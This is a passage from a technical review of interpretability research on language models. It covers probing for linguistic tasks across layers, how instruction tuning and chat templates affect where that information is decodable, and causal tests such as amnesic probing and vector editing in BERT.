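Summarisation ranks first mainly because the other tasks predict its vectors badly, with an average score of 0.82, compared with 1.11 for syntax, the easiest target. The tasks differ little as sources. Summarisation predicts the others' vectors with an average score of 1.03, and semantic roles, the weakest source, with 0.98. Under the median score that Darrin and colleagues used, which considers only how well a task predicts the others, coreference would rank first with 1.07 and summarisation second with 1.04.

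A task can be hard to predict even if it includes no other tasks. Summarisation may be hard to predict because training on free-form summaries changed the vectors in a way that training on lists of names or grammatical relations did not. Also, the most inclusive task in the artificial experiment was the easiest to predict. If higher entropy explains that result, something else must explain the low scores for predicting summarisation.

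Comparing different sources for the same target avoids the problem of unequal targets, and these comparisons gave the right answers in the artificial experiment. On the news tasks, they count against the idea that summarisation includes the other tasks. If a summariser's vectors contained the information needed for NER, they should predict a name recogniser's vectors better than a parser's vectors do, but the parser's vectors score higher (1.095 against 1.041). Summarisation is also the worst of the four sources for predicting semantic roles and syntax. It is best only for coreference, where it scores 0.959 against 0.938 for syntax.

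Much of every score probably has nothing to do with the tasks. Fosse and colleagues argue that the mutual information between two models' vectors can't exceed the information that the $U$ model's vectors contain about the answers to $V$. Their argument assumes that the $V$ model's vectors depend on the text only through those answers. Real vectors contain much more, and Nikolaou and colleagues found that a decoder's vectors are normally enough to identify the whole text. Two models given the same article therefore share information about its topic, length and wording. The models for different tasks also started from the same weights. Even the lowest score in the news experiment, for predicting summarisation's vectors from those for semantic roles, is two thirds of the score for predicting summarisation's vectors from themselves.

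Task difficulty might also explain the ranking. Fosse and colleagues scored the generated answers with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100. The averages were 98 for syntax, 86 for entities, 81 for semantic roles, 58 for coreference and 49 for summarisation. This order matches the ranking by inclusion, except for the positions of entities and semantic roles. Summaries score low partly because a good summary can differ from the reference. The theory also assumes that each model does its task as well as possible, which is unlikely for coreference.

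The researchers tried two alternative comparisons. In the first, they gave a model trained on one task the prompt for another and scored its answer. The results agreed only loosely with information sufficiency. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 0.29 to 0.43 with Rouge and −0.03 to 0.23 with a measure of similarity in meaning. The researchers think the different output formats are the main reason. In the second, they compared the matrices that LoRA had added to each model. By two of three distance measures, summarisation was far from the other tasks and syntax was close to semantic roles. This supports the view that summarisation is different, but a distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show that summarisation includes any of the other tasks.

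Even a reliable measure of inclusion would not locate the pipeline inside a single model, because each set of vectors comes from a separately fine-tuned copy. The ranking compares the same layers across these copies, so it can't show that a Llama or Mistral model without this fine-tuning processes syntax before coreference, or uses either to write a summary. Fosse and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept and plan to estimate deficiency directly, which would take the tasks' answers into account and make the comparison truly directional.

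### Which words survive into a summary

Part of summarisation can be turned into labels that a probe can learn to predict. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) describes some systems that build a summary entirely from selected sentences, and others that select passages first and then pass them to a program that writes new text. In both cases, the selection step marks each piece of the source as selected or not.

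The labels can come from the model itself. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models for summaries of the same document at lengths from 10 to 200 words, on the assumption that a model short of space will drop the least important content first. Zhou and colleagues used a similar method, with ten summaries of 10, 20, 30 and up to 100 words. The importance of a word is the share of those summaries that contain it:

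$$\hat{I}(w) = \frac{\text{number of summaries that contain } w}{10}$$

Suppose a model writes ten summaries of an article about Meridian Bank. If "Leipzig" appears in nine of them and "Monday" only in the two longest, "Leipzig" scores 0.9 and "Monday" scores 0.2.

Zhou and colleagues collected 274,330 summaries from seven models, covering 3,000 English news articles, 819 English chat conversations and 100 French call-centre dialogues. About half of the scored words had the lowest score, 0.1, and only 6–8% scored 0.8 or more. Names and central events scored highest in English.

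These scores reflect what a model includes in a summary, which may differ from what a person would include. According to Zhou and colleagues, the earlier study found only a weak correlation between what the models included and human judgements of importance. Their own scores also depend on exact word matches, so "close" gets no credit if a summary replaces it with "shut".

### At which layers is importance decodable?

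Zhou and colleagues probed six instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama family and four from Qwen2.5, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used 300 of the news articles and all the dialogues, and held out a fifth of the data for testing. The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer. If a word occurred several times in a text, they averaged its vectors. In the main experiment, they trained a separate probe for each model layer to match the distribution of importance over a whole article or dialogue.

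Two metrics measure how well the probes perform. Spearman correlation compares the predicted and actual order of all the words. NDCG@10 ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a probe places the most important words in its top ten.

The baseline probes were trained on vectors extracted in the same way from models with all weights reset to random values. For English, probes on the trained models scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the baseline on NDCG@10. They also beat TextRank, an older method that scores words by their connections within the text. TextRank reached 0.42–0.45 on news and 0.50–0.55 on chats. On the French dialogues, the gap between the trained and randomised models was smaller.

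Scores rose through the early layers and usually peaked in the middle-to-late ones. Zhou and colleagues give these examples, for Spearman correlation:

| Model | Texts | Probe training | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | news | whole article | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | news | whole article | about 32 of 48 | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | chats | word by word | 10 of 16 | 63% |
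| Qwen2.5 1.5B | chats | word by word | 25 of 28 | 89% |

The peak is clearer for news than for chats, where the Spearman correlation stayed fairly stable over many layers. On the chats, giving the probe every layer at once improved only slightly on the best single layer, raising the correlation from 0.56 to 0.58 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.70 to 0.72 for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

Larger models did not consistently score higher. On news, the all-layer probes reached 0.66 for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.64 for the Qwen model with 14 billion.

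Zhou and colleagues also examined attention, which needs no trained probe. For each attention head (one of several units that compute attention in a layer), they summed the attention each word received while the model processed the text. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best of the 512 heads was in layer 13 and scored 0.77 on NDCG@10 for the chats. By Spearman correlation, the best heads were in the middle layers of the Llama models and the final layers of the Qwen models, so the best depth again depends on the model family.

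### What else the importance probe could detect

The random-weight baseline controls for one shortcut. A randomised model still gives each token its own vector, so a probe can learn that "the" and "but" are rarely important. It can't easily recognise an unfamiliar name as a name, though, because random vectors, unlike trained ones, don't group similar words together. Since names had the highest importance scores in English, part of the trained model's advantage over the baseline may come from detecting names, which is closer to NER than to summarisation. A control for this would test whether the probe can rank the names within an article, for example by scoring a bank that is closing a branch above a bank mentioned in passing.

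A word's position is another possible cue. News articles put the main facts first, and Zhou and colleagues found that the models favoured early content, most strongly in news. They compared the models' choices with a baseline that counts words near the start of a text, but did not compare the probes with it. A probe that also received each word's position would show how much the layers add.

These models are also decoders, so the vector for "Leipzig" in an opening sentence contains no information about whether the article later returns to the city. Averaging the vectors of repeated words partly solves this, because the later vectors reflect more of the article. For a word that occurs only once, near the start, the probe has little context from which to predict its importance, so a low score doesn't show that the model fails to work this out later.

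We would expect a middle-to-late peak if selecting content depended on entities and coreference, but the peak doesn't show that summarisation comes after them. Zhou and colleagues did not probe the pipeline tasks in the same models, and depths from separate studies are hard to compare because they can vary widely between model families, as they did for semantic roles in GPT-2 and Pythia. A direct comparison would require training the same kind of probe on coreference and importance, using the same documents and model. It would still cover only the choice of content, because these probes are applied only to the source text, while the model combines facts and words them as it writes, in the vectors of the summary's own tokens.

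## Does instruction tuning move or reorder the stages?

Researchers first studied this kind of question by fine-tuning BERT on a single task. In *What Happens to BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant and colleagues found changes mainly in the upper layers, although training on dependency parsing altered most of the model. In *How Transfer Learning Impacts Linguistic Knowledge in Deep NLP Models* (2021), Durrani and colleagues found that linguistic information became more concentrated in the lower layers as the higher ones specialised in the new task. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019), van Aken and colleagues found that training BERT to answer questions had little effect on what their probes could detect.

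Instruction tuning, which covers many tasks at once, seems to leave grammar and meaning decodable from the input tokens at about the same layers as before. It seems to change more at the positions where the model produces its answer. Whether it reorders the pipeline is still open, because researchers do not appear to have measured the depths of POS tagging, parsing, NER, semantic roles and coreference in both a base model and its tuned version.

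### Form and meaning before and after tuning

The clearest evidence for little change comes from He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*. They probed the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word:

| Property | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Pairs in English, Chinese and German |
|---|---|---|---|
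| Form | The cats annoy Tim. | The cats annoys Tim. | 67,000; 16,000; 8,000 |
| Meaning | A whisk adds air to a mixture. | A cup adds air to a mixture. | 49,340 in each language |

At each layer, a linear probe received the vector of the sentence's last token and predicted whether the sentence was acceptable. The researchers also trained the probe on random vectors, giving each sentence a fixed one, and used its score $r$ to adjust the real score:

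$$\text{adjusted } F_1 = F_1 \times 2(1 - r)$$

If the random vectors give 0.5, the real score stays the same. If they give 0.6, a real score of 0.90 falls to 0.72.

To compare depths, He and colleagues found the first layer where each score reached 95% of its peak. In all six models, form scores generally reached this point at an earlier layer than meaning scores. For both, the average difference between base and chat versions was close to zero at every layer.

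The method can detect changes in depth, since Llama 3 reached 95% of its peak for meaning in significantly fewer layers than Llama 2. The lack of difference between base and chat versions is therefore more informative than it would be if the measure never changed.

Tuning did improve the models' answers to direct questions about grammar. Across the six models, probes on the last layer scored 97% on syntax, while the models scored only 56.1% when a prompt asked them which sentence was better. After tuning, the gap between the probes' scores and the models' own shrank for form but changed little for meaning. He et al. conclude that tuning helps a model express grammatical knowledge it already has.

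The test itself could explain some of the stability. Syntax scores were near 97%, which left little room for improvement. The random vectors also contain no information about words, so comparing against them can't show whether a probe has learned which words tend to appear in acceptable sentences. A probe that had learned this would work equally well on the base and chat versions.

The order is also much coarser than the pipeline. The form tests mix agreement, word order and other kinds of grammar. The meaning tests mostly require knowledge of everyday objects, such as that a whisk adds air to a mixture, and the pipeline has no stage for such knowledge between parsing and coreference.

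### Higher scores for grammar, mixed results for meaning

Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) found larger differences with *Holmes*, a benchmark that trains linear probes on 208 English data sets and groups the results into five categories. Syntax includes POS tags, constituents and dependencies; semantics includes entities and semantic roles; and discourse includes coreference. The other two categories are morphology, which covers agreement and irregular word forms, and reasoning.

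They compared models by winning rate, the percentage of comparisons with other models that a model wins. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points, for some tuned versions of Llama 2:

| Tuned model | Morphology | Syntax | Semantics | Discourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | −8 | +5 | −6 | −2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | +9 | +6 | 0 | +1 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | +24 | +13 | +3 | +13 |
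| Vicuna 13B | +26 | +9 | 0 | +2 |
| Tülu 2 13B | +6 | +3 | −13 | −13 |
| Orca 2 13B | 0 | −4 | −6 | −2 |
| Reported average, 11 tuned models | +10 | +5 | −3 | −1 |

The four 13B models started from the same base model, but their changes in morphology range from 0 to +26, so the effect depends on the tuning data and method. The researchers suggest that data quality matters, since Vicuna's developers used fewer but better examples than Tülu's. Larger models also tended to gain more.

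A winning rate can exaggerate small differences, because when several models score almost the same, a tiny improvement can move one of them past all the others. This may partly explain why *Holmes* reports clear changes where He and colleagues found almost none.

The benchmark also probes only the last layer, so it can't show whether tuning moved a task to a different layer. If syntax were easiest to decode at layer 14 of 32 and tuning preserved more of that information in later layers, the last-layer score would rise even though syntax still became decodable at the same depth. The category averages hide individual pipeline steps, since NER and SRL are only a small part of the 67 semantic data sets, which also cover metaphor, sentiment and tense.

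### Where the vectors themselves change

A model's vectors can change even if a probe's score does not. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, measured these changes in Llama 2 7B without training probes. They used Flan, a collection of more than 60 language data sets with written instructions, and compared three kinds of model:

- the original base model
- one model tuned on all the tasks
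- a set of control models, each tuned on a single task

For each task, they gave the same instructions to its control model and to one of the first two models, and compared the last token's vectors at every layer. If the vectors were similar, they inferred that the model already represented the text in the way that training on that task produces.

They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $Y$ and $Z$ hold the vectors from the two models, with one row per text and the average of each column subtracted. Then

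$$\mathrm{CKA}(Y,Z) = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_Y K_Z)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_Y K_Y)\,\mathrm{Tr}(K_Z K_Z)}}, \qquad K_Y = YY^\top, \quad K_Z = ZZ^\top$$

Each entry of $K_Y$ shows how similar two texts are in the first model, and $K_Z$ does the same for the second. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the texts the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

Suppose two models each assign one number to each of four texts. Two texts are about banks and two are about football, and in each pair one text asks for a summary and the other for a translation. The first model separates the texts by topic and gives 1, 1, −1 and −1. The second separates them by request and gives 1, −1, 1 and −1. The CKA between the two models is 0. If the second model had given 3, 3, −3 and −3, the CKA would be 1.

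In the base model, similarity to the control models was high in the early layers and generally fell with depth. It stayed high for sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, but was low for coreference, summarisation and translation. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict the next token is not enough for it to encode the tasks with low similarity. Low CKA similarity doesn't establish this, because it shows only that task training rearranged the vectors. A probe might still have found coreference links in the base model's vectors.

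The model tuned on all tasks had a different pattern, which the researchers divided into three groups of layers:

| Layers | Relative depth | Name | Similarity to the control models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 3–28% | shared | lower than the base model's for many tasks |
| 10–15 | 31–47% | transition | rises to a high level for all tasks |
| 16–32 | 50–100% | refinement | remains high |

Two other measurements support the middle boundary. From about layer 10, it took more dimensions to account for 99% of the variation among the tuned model's vectors than among the base model's. Visualisations also showed clearer separation between groups of tasks in the tuned model from that layer on. In Mistral 7B, Fosse and colleagues chose layers with the same numbers as these transition layers because those layers seemed to hold the most task-specific information. Both models have 32 layers and were tuned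 with LoRA, so the agreement may not extend to other designs or to full fine-tuning.

The grouping did not hold for seven tasks that the researchers left out of training, including judging grammar and distinguishing word senses. Similarity varied widely from task to task, and no transition layers were visible. The three groups therefore partly describe what the model learned about its training tasks.

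They also describe something different from the pipeline's stages. "Transition" means that vectors start to resemble those of a model trained to perform the requested task. Part of this resemblance may come from the expected form of the answer, such as a label or a translated sentence, which the base model never learned from these data. A model could change in this way while its probes for POS tags and dependencies still peaked at the same layers.

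### One construction at three points

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Linguists call this relation "control". Picking the noun nearest to "leave" gives the right answer with "told" but the wrong one with "promised".

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, used this contrast to separate what a probe can read from what a model says. They wrote 48 items, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, and measured three kinds of accuracy:

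- **Probe:** the best linear classifier on any layer, using vectors of the two names, the second verb or a combination of these.
- **Output head:** the best result from feeding a layer's vector directly into the model's output layer, as Aoyama and Schneider did with BERT.
- **Behaviour:** how often the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, averaged over two question formats.

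These are the scores before and after tuning. The study does not give output-head scores for two of the pairs.

| Model | Probe | Output head | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.938 → 0.833 | 0.708 → 0.667 | 0.594 → 0.510 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.986 → 0.958 | – | 0.708 → 0.771 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.812 → 0.625 | 0.688 → 0.583 | 0.573 → 0.510 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.958 → 0.750 | – | 0.708 → 0.708 |
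| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.604 → 0.667 | 0.604 → 0.583 | 0.562 → 0.469 |

Lu and colleagues emphasise that tuning harmed the smallest Qwen3 model's behaviour more than its encoding, because the behavioural score fell by 14.1% in relative terms and the probe score by 11.2%. In percentage points, however, the probe score fell more, by 10.5 against 8.4. In both Llama models, the probe score fell more by either calculation. These results don't support a general rule that tuning changes only how a model uses information.

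The probe's fall from 0.938 to 0.833 is also a difference of only five items. Averaged over three random seeds for the probe, the fall was smaller, from 0.924 to 0.847. Behavioural scores were already close to the 50% expected from guessing. The base and tuned Qwen3 0.6B models scored 0.531 and 0.500 in one format, and 0.552 and 0.562 in another, when averaged over both orders of the answer options. Much of the apparent loss in behaviour may therefore depend on how the question presents its options.

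Lu and colleagues also trained probes without one of the verbs and tested them on sentences that contained it. For the "promised" type, the probes did much worse on the new verb in all the smaller models tested, so their earlier scores partly reflect learning which verbs go with which answer. Probes for this type passed the test only in the tuned Qwen3 14B, while probes for the "told" type passed in every model.

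The most direct evidence for a change in depth comes from activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. The researchers replaced the vectors of the two names and the second verb at one layer at a time, then looked for the layer where this best repaired wrong answers to "promised" questions:

| Model | Best probe layer | Best patching layer |
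|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, tuned | 16 | 26 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 17 | 27 |

Within each tuned model, the best probe layer and the best patching layer are about ten layers apart. Lu and colleagues describe this distance as a shift under instruction tuning, but the patching layer moved by only six to eight layers between the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 0.6B, the only pair they patched. The ten-layer distance also uses the best probe layers for both types of sentence together. For "promised" sentences alone, the tuned model's best probe was at layer 19, which reduces its distance from the patching layer to seven.

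The size of the shift in the patching peak from the base model to the tuned one is uncertain. Each search started at the best probe layer, so it could not have found a peak below layer 18 in the base model. If the true peak was lower, the shift was larger than eight layers. The test also covers only one construction in one small pair of models, and the study has no base version of the larger Qwen3 model for comparison.

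### Input words and output positions

These results are easier to reconcile when we consider which token each vector comes from. Suppose a prompt contains the Meridian Bank sentence, followed by "Which company is closing a branch?" Vectors at the input words, such as "Meridian" and "close", represent the text the model has received. At the final token of the question, the model has to prepare its answer. A probe for semantic roles at the input words could therefore peak at the same layer before and after tuning, even if tuning considerably changed the vectors at the end of the question.

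Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, tested input and output positions separately. They used five yes/no tasks with 5,000 examples each: judging grammar, recognising stereotypes, checking simple reasoning, applying knowledge of the world, and tracking what characters in a story believe. At every layer, they trained one linear probe on the average vector of the input text and another on the average vector of the output tokens, both to predict the correct judgement.

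The researchers first varied the prompt by putting the instruction before the text, putting it after the text, or replacing it with four solved examples. The input probe's accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points around its average, compared with 2.2 for the output probe. When they replaced the instruction with an unrelated question about how often the letter "a" occurred, accuracy fell by 2 points for the input probe and 10 for the output probe.

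They then gave the instruction-first prompt to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For the input text, probe performance after tuning barely changed at lower layers and improved slightly at upper layers, but it peaked at the same layer. The output probes improved substantially. In a separate comparison of model sizes, the peaks were at higher layers in larger models, so this method can also detect a change in depth.

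The result for output tokens may have a simpler explanation than a change in internal processing. A probe trained on the vector of the answer itself can learn to recognise "yes" and "no", and its accuracy will then rise whenever the model answers more questions correctly. For example, if tuning raises the model's accuracy from 55% to 70%, a probe that only identifies the answer will improve by the same amount. The output probes agreed with the models' answers most often in the early layers, which fits this explanation. Probing the last token before the answer would avoid the problem.

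The researchers also blocked attention to the instruction. Answer accuracy fell by 4 points when they blocked it only for the input words, and by 58 points when they blocked it for all later tokens. In the second case, the input probe's score fell by only 0.8 points and the output probe's by 3.0. Accuracy with the ordinary prompt was about 66%, so the larger block left it near 8%, far below the 50% expected from random yes/no answers. Most of the failures were therefore probably answers in the wrong form, and the researchers acknowledge that losing information about the answer format could explain part of the fall.

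With these qualifications, the difference in token position explains several differences between the studies. He and colleagues probed the end of a sentence without an instruction and found little change. Zhao and colleagues probed the last token of an instruction, where the model is about to answer, and found a large reorganisation starting about a third of the way up the model. In Qwen3 0.6B, the best probe layer at the input words moved only from 18 to 16, while the layer where patching repaired the answer moved much higher. The patched vectors were also those of the input words, so the patching result concerns when these vectors affect the answer, rather than a change at the answer's own position.

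CKA and probing also respond to different kinds of change. If tuning adds a strong signal for "this is a translation request", the CKA score will reflect it because the texts' representations are now arranged differently relative to each other. A POS probe can still use the same part of the vector as before.

This explanation applies more to depth than to the amount of decodable information. Probes on the input words lost up to 21 points in Lu and colleagues' experiment, and the *Holmes* probes also use vectors from the input. Tuning can therefore make a property easier or harder to decode without changing the layer where it peaks.

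Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, studied the order of information in responses from three tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. Their probes predicted whether a response met one of nine requirements, using vectors from the markers between prompt and response, the response itself and its end marker.

| Early layers | Later layers |
|---|---|
| number of characters | containing a given word |
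| number of words | formal or informal style |
| valid JSON, a data format | positive or negative sentiment |
| avoiding a given word | topic |
| | toxicity |

Accuracy for the early group passed 90% within the first few layers. The researchers conclude that structural requirements emerge early and semantic ones late. The two requirements about a given word don't fit this division, because both depend on whether the word occurs in the response. The difference in their depths may come from the examples in each data set.

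Probe accuracy was near 50% at the markers before the response and rose to 85–95% within it. A requirement can thus become decodable only once there is text that meets or breaks it. For sentiment or length, the probe may just detect a property of that text, as it would in human-written text. The study includes no base models, so the order it reports could have existed before tuning. That order resembles the order of form and meaning that He and colleagues found in both base and chat models.

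### Is the difference in the weights or the prompt?

Chat models normally receive text inside a template, which adds markers for the user's message and the start of the model's reply. Every later token can attend to these markers. The template can also change which token comes last, so a probe on the last token may read a marker instead of a word.

Here are invented layers at which syntax is most decodable:

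| Model | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 14 | unreliable |
| Tuned | 14 | 17 |

Comparing the base model on plain text with the tuned model in its template shows a shift of three layers. The shift appears only when the template is present, and the new weights have no effect on plain text. Testing the tuned model with and without the template separates the effect of the weights from that of the template. *As a Language Model* (2026) recommends this method and applies it to how models refer to themselves.

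The fourth combination, a base model with a chat template, is often not useful. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when prompts contained the template's markers. The base model therefore received plain questions, while the tuned model received chat prompts. The word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's answers to introspective questions and in 35% of the tuned model's, but the paper notes that this comparison mixes the effects of tuning and template.

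Leaving out the chat template can make models easier to compare. *LLM DNA* (2025) identifies related models from their responses, and its accuracy rose by 1–3% when tuned models received plain prompts like those for base models. However, plain prompts test a chat model outside the format its developers trained it to use.

Changing the prompt can also change the depth a probe measures, even when the model's weights stay the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones. With an instruction added to the prompt, the probes sometimes succeeded only at a later layer, and this effect was strongest for one set of statements. The probes learned similar directions for differently worded instructions, but these were mostly different from the directions learned without an instruction. If a base model is given a bare sentence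 and a tuned model is given an instruction, a difference in depth between them could therefore come entirely from the prompt.

The comparisons differ in what they hold constant:

| Study | Text given to base and tuned versions | Where the vectors come from |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | the same sentences, without an instruction | last token of the sentence |
| Waldis and colleagues, *Holmes* | the same labelled texts | labelled words or an average, last layer only |
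| Zhao and colleagues | the same task instructions | last token of the instruction |
| Lu and colleagues | the same sentences and questions | names and second verb |
| Waldis and colleagues (2026) | the same prompt, instruction first | input words and output tokens |
| Rocchetti and Ferrara | no base model | markers around the response, and the response |

Five of the six studies therefore control for wording, but none treats the chat template as a separate factor. Rocchetti and Ferrara's test of whether their signals are specific to instructions varies wording and template together, because the prompts with requirements used a template and the open-ended ones did not.

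There is even less evidence on the pipeline's order. Fosse and colleagues' rankings differed between some base and instruct models, but the rankings don't measure how deep in the model each task falls. The paired models in Li and Subramani's collection would suit a direct test, although the published tasks cover only word identity and inflection. The test would run the same edge-probing sentences through each base model and its tuned version as plain text, then through the tuned version again inside its chat template. It would need scores from every layer for each pipeline task, not only the best layers.

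## Does the model use the information that probes find, in that order?

Language models use only some of the linguistic information that probes find, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses what the probe found. Researchers test for use by changing a model's vectors or layers and seeing what else changes. These experiments give little support to a strict pipeline. Models depend heavily on their first layer, but many still make most of the same predictions when two neighbouring middle layers are swapped.

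### Information that is present but ignored

Suppose a vector contains two numbers. The first, $p$, is 1 if the subject is plural, and the second, $b$, is 1 if the text is about a bank. The rest of the model chooses between "close" and "closes" with the score

$$4p + 0b - 2$$

where a positive score favours "close". A probe can read both numbers perfectly. Setting $p$ to 0 changes the choice for every plural subject, but setting $b$ to 0 never changes it. The model may have used $b$ in an earlier layer, after which it simply stayed in the residual stream.

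### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from the vectors of the 12-layer BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses from every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
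4. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the original ones.

If the classifier uses a single direction $w$, step 2 replaces each vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

For $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, this gives $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. Since $w \cdot h' = 0$, the classifier gets no information from this direction. Other directions may still encode the property, so the process repeats. Removing the information about 12 broad POS tags took 22 rounds and removed 264 of the 768 dimensions.

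Losing that many dimensions could harm predictions regardless of what information they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. At the last layer, with the word visible to BERT, the model predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Dimensions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
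|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Detailed POS tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Broad POS tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Entity types | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are decodable but unused, at least at this point in the model. A probe finds them far more often than chance, yet removing them made word predictions very slightly better. Removing POS tags or entity types harmed these predictions much more than removing random directions did.

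Elazar and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that dependency labels matter too. Removing the labels left only 30 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random was almost as harmful. When they hid the word from BERT, both kinds of removal gave the same accuracy, 4.67%. By their own rule, this result is not evidence that BERT uses the labels.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property was close to zero ($p = 0.871$). With only six properties, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The properties also took up different numbers of dimensions, which makes the effects of removing them hard to compare.

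Removing POS affected some word classes much more than others. With the word hidden, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. After the removal, BERT often replaced grammatical words with nouns and verbs, in one case predicting "rotate" instead of "and".

### Where removal does the most damage

Elazar and colleagues also removed each property from one layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. When the word to be predicted was masked, removing part of speech (POS) hurt prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12, removing entity types at layer 4, and removing phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. Apart from the second peak for POS, this resembles the textbook order, which puts tagging first.

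When the word was visible, as in the study by Tenney, Das and Pavlick, the early peaks disappeared. Removing POS or entity types reduced word accuracy most at layer 11, where it was 41 and 31 points lower, respectively, than after random removal. Yet an ordinary probe could read POS with over 80% accuracy at every layer. The researchers conclude that BERT relies on POS much later than the pipeline account suggests.

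A simpler explanation is that BERT may use POS in its early layers but recover from its removal in later ones. When the researchers removed POS from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of tagging accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points when they removed it from a higher layer. The method removes only what a linear classifier can read, so later layers can rebuild the tags from the remaining information. After removal at layer 11, only one layer is left to do this.

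After removing a property, Elazar and colleagues probed the later layers only for that same property. They therefore did not test whether one step depends on another, for example whether removing POS information makes entity types harder to decode.

### Editing vectors, and the problem of spare copies

Researchers can also change a property's value instead of removing it. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) uses sentences with two possible parses, such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall." The missing verb is "was" if its subject is "the dog" and "were" if its subject is "the girl and the dog".

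They trained a probe $p$ to predict the parse from BERT's vectors and then kept the probe fixed while changing a sentence's vectors $z$ in small steps:

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta \, \nabla_z \, \mathcal{L}\big(p(z),\, s'\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the desired parse, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from it, and $\eta$ is the step size. After enough steps, the probe outputs the desired parse when given the edited vectors. If BERT uses the same information as the probe, "were" should become more likely after editing towards the plural parse, and "was" after editing towards the singular parse.

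The method can miss a real effect if the vectors contain the same information twice. Suppose $z = (s, s)$, where $s$ is 1 for the plural parse and 0 for the singular one. The model uses the first copy, but the probe learns from the second. Using the probe to edit $(1, 1)$ towards the singular parse gives $(1, 0)$. The probe's output changes and the model's does not, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model does not use syntax.

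Tucker and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in BERT. They split its 768-number vectors at layer 4 in half and estimated how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the parse tree. The estimates were 2.2 nats for the first half, 2.6 for the second and 2.7 for the whole vector (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the halves held entirely different information, the whole would contain 4.8 nats.

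They used dropout, which hides a random part of the vector from the probe at each training step. Because either copy may be missing, the probe learns to use both, and later edits change both. Hewitt and Liang had found that dropout did not stop probes from memorising, but here it serves another purpose.

The researchers tested the edits on four versions of BERT:

| Version | Effect of editing the parse |
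|---|---|
| Original BERT | present with one type of ordinary probe, larger with dropout |
| Trained to answer questions | small or erratic with ordinary probes, clear with dropout |
| Two versions trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | none with any probe |

Earlier work had found no effect in the question-answering model. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing, so greater probe accuracy does not explain the new effects. Editing vectors towards the correct parse also improved the model's answers to questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" This improvement is better evidence that the model uses the information than a fall in accuracy would be, since damaging the vectors would be unlikely to improve the answers.

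The negative result for the other two versions is less certain. On the ambiguous sentences, both always answered that the second sentence followed from the first, and such a strong bias may be hard to shift. In a second test, one of them already scored 99%, so the correct parse could hardly have raised its score.

### Does a better probe score mean better grammar?

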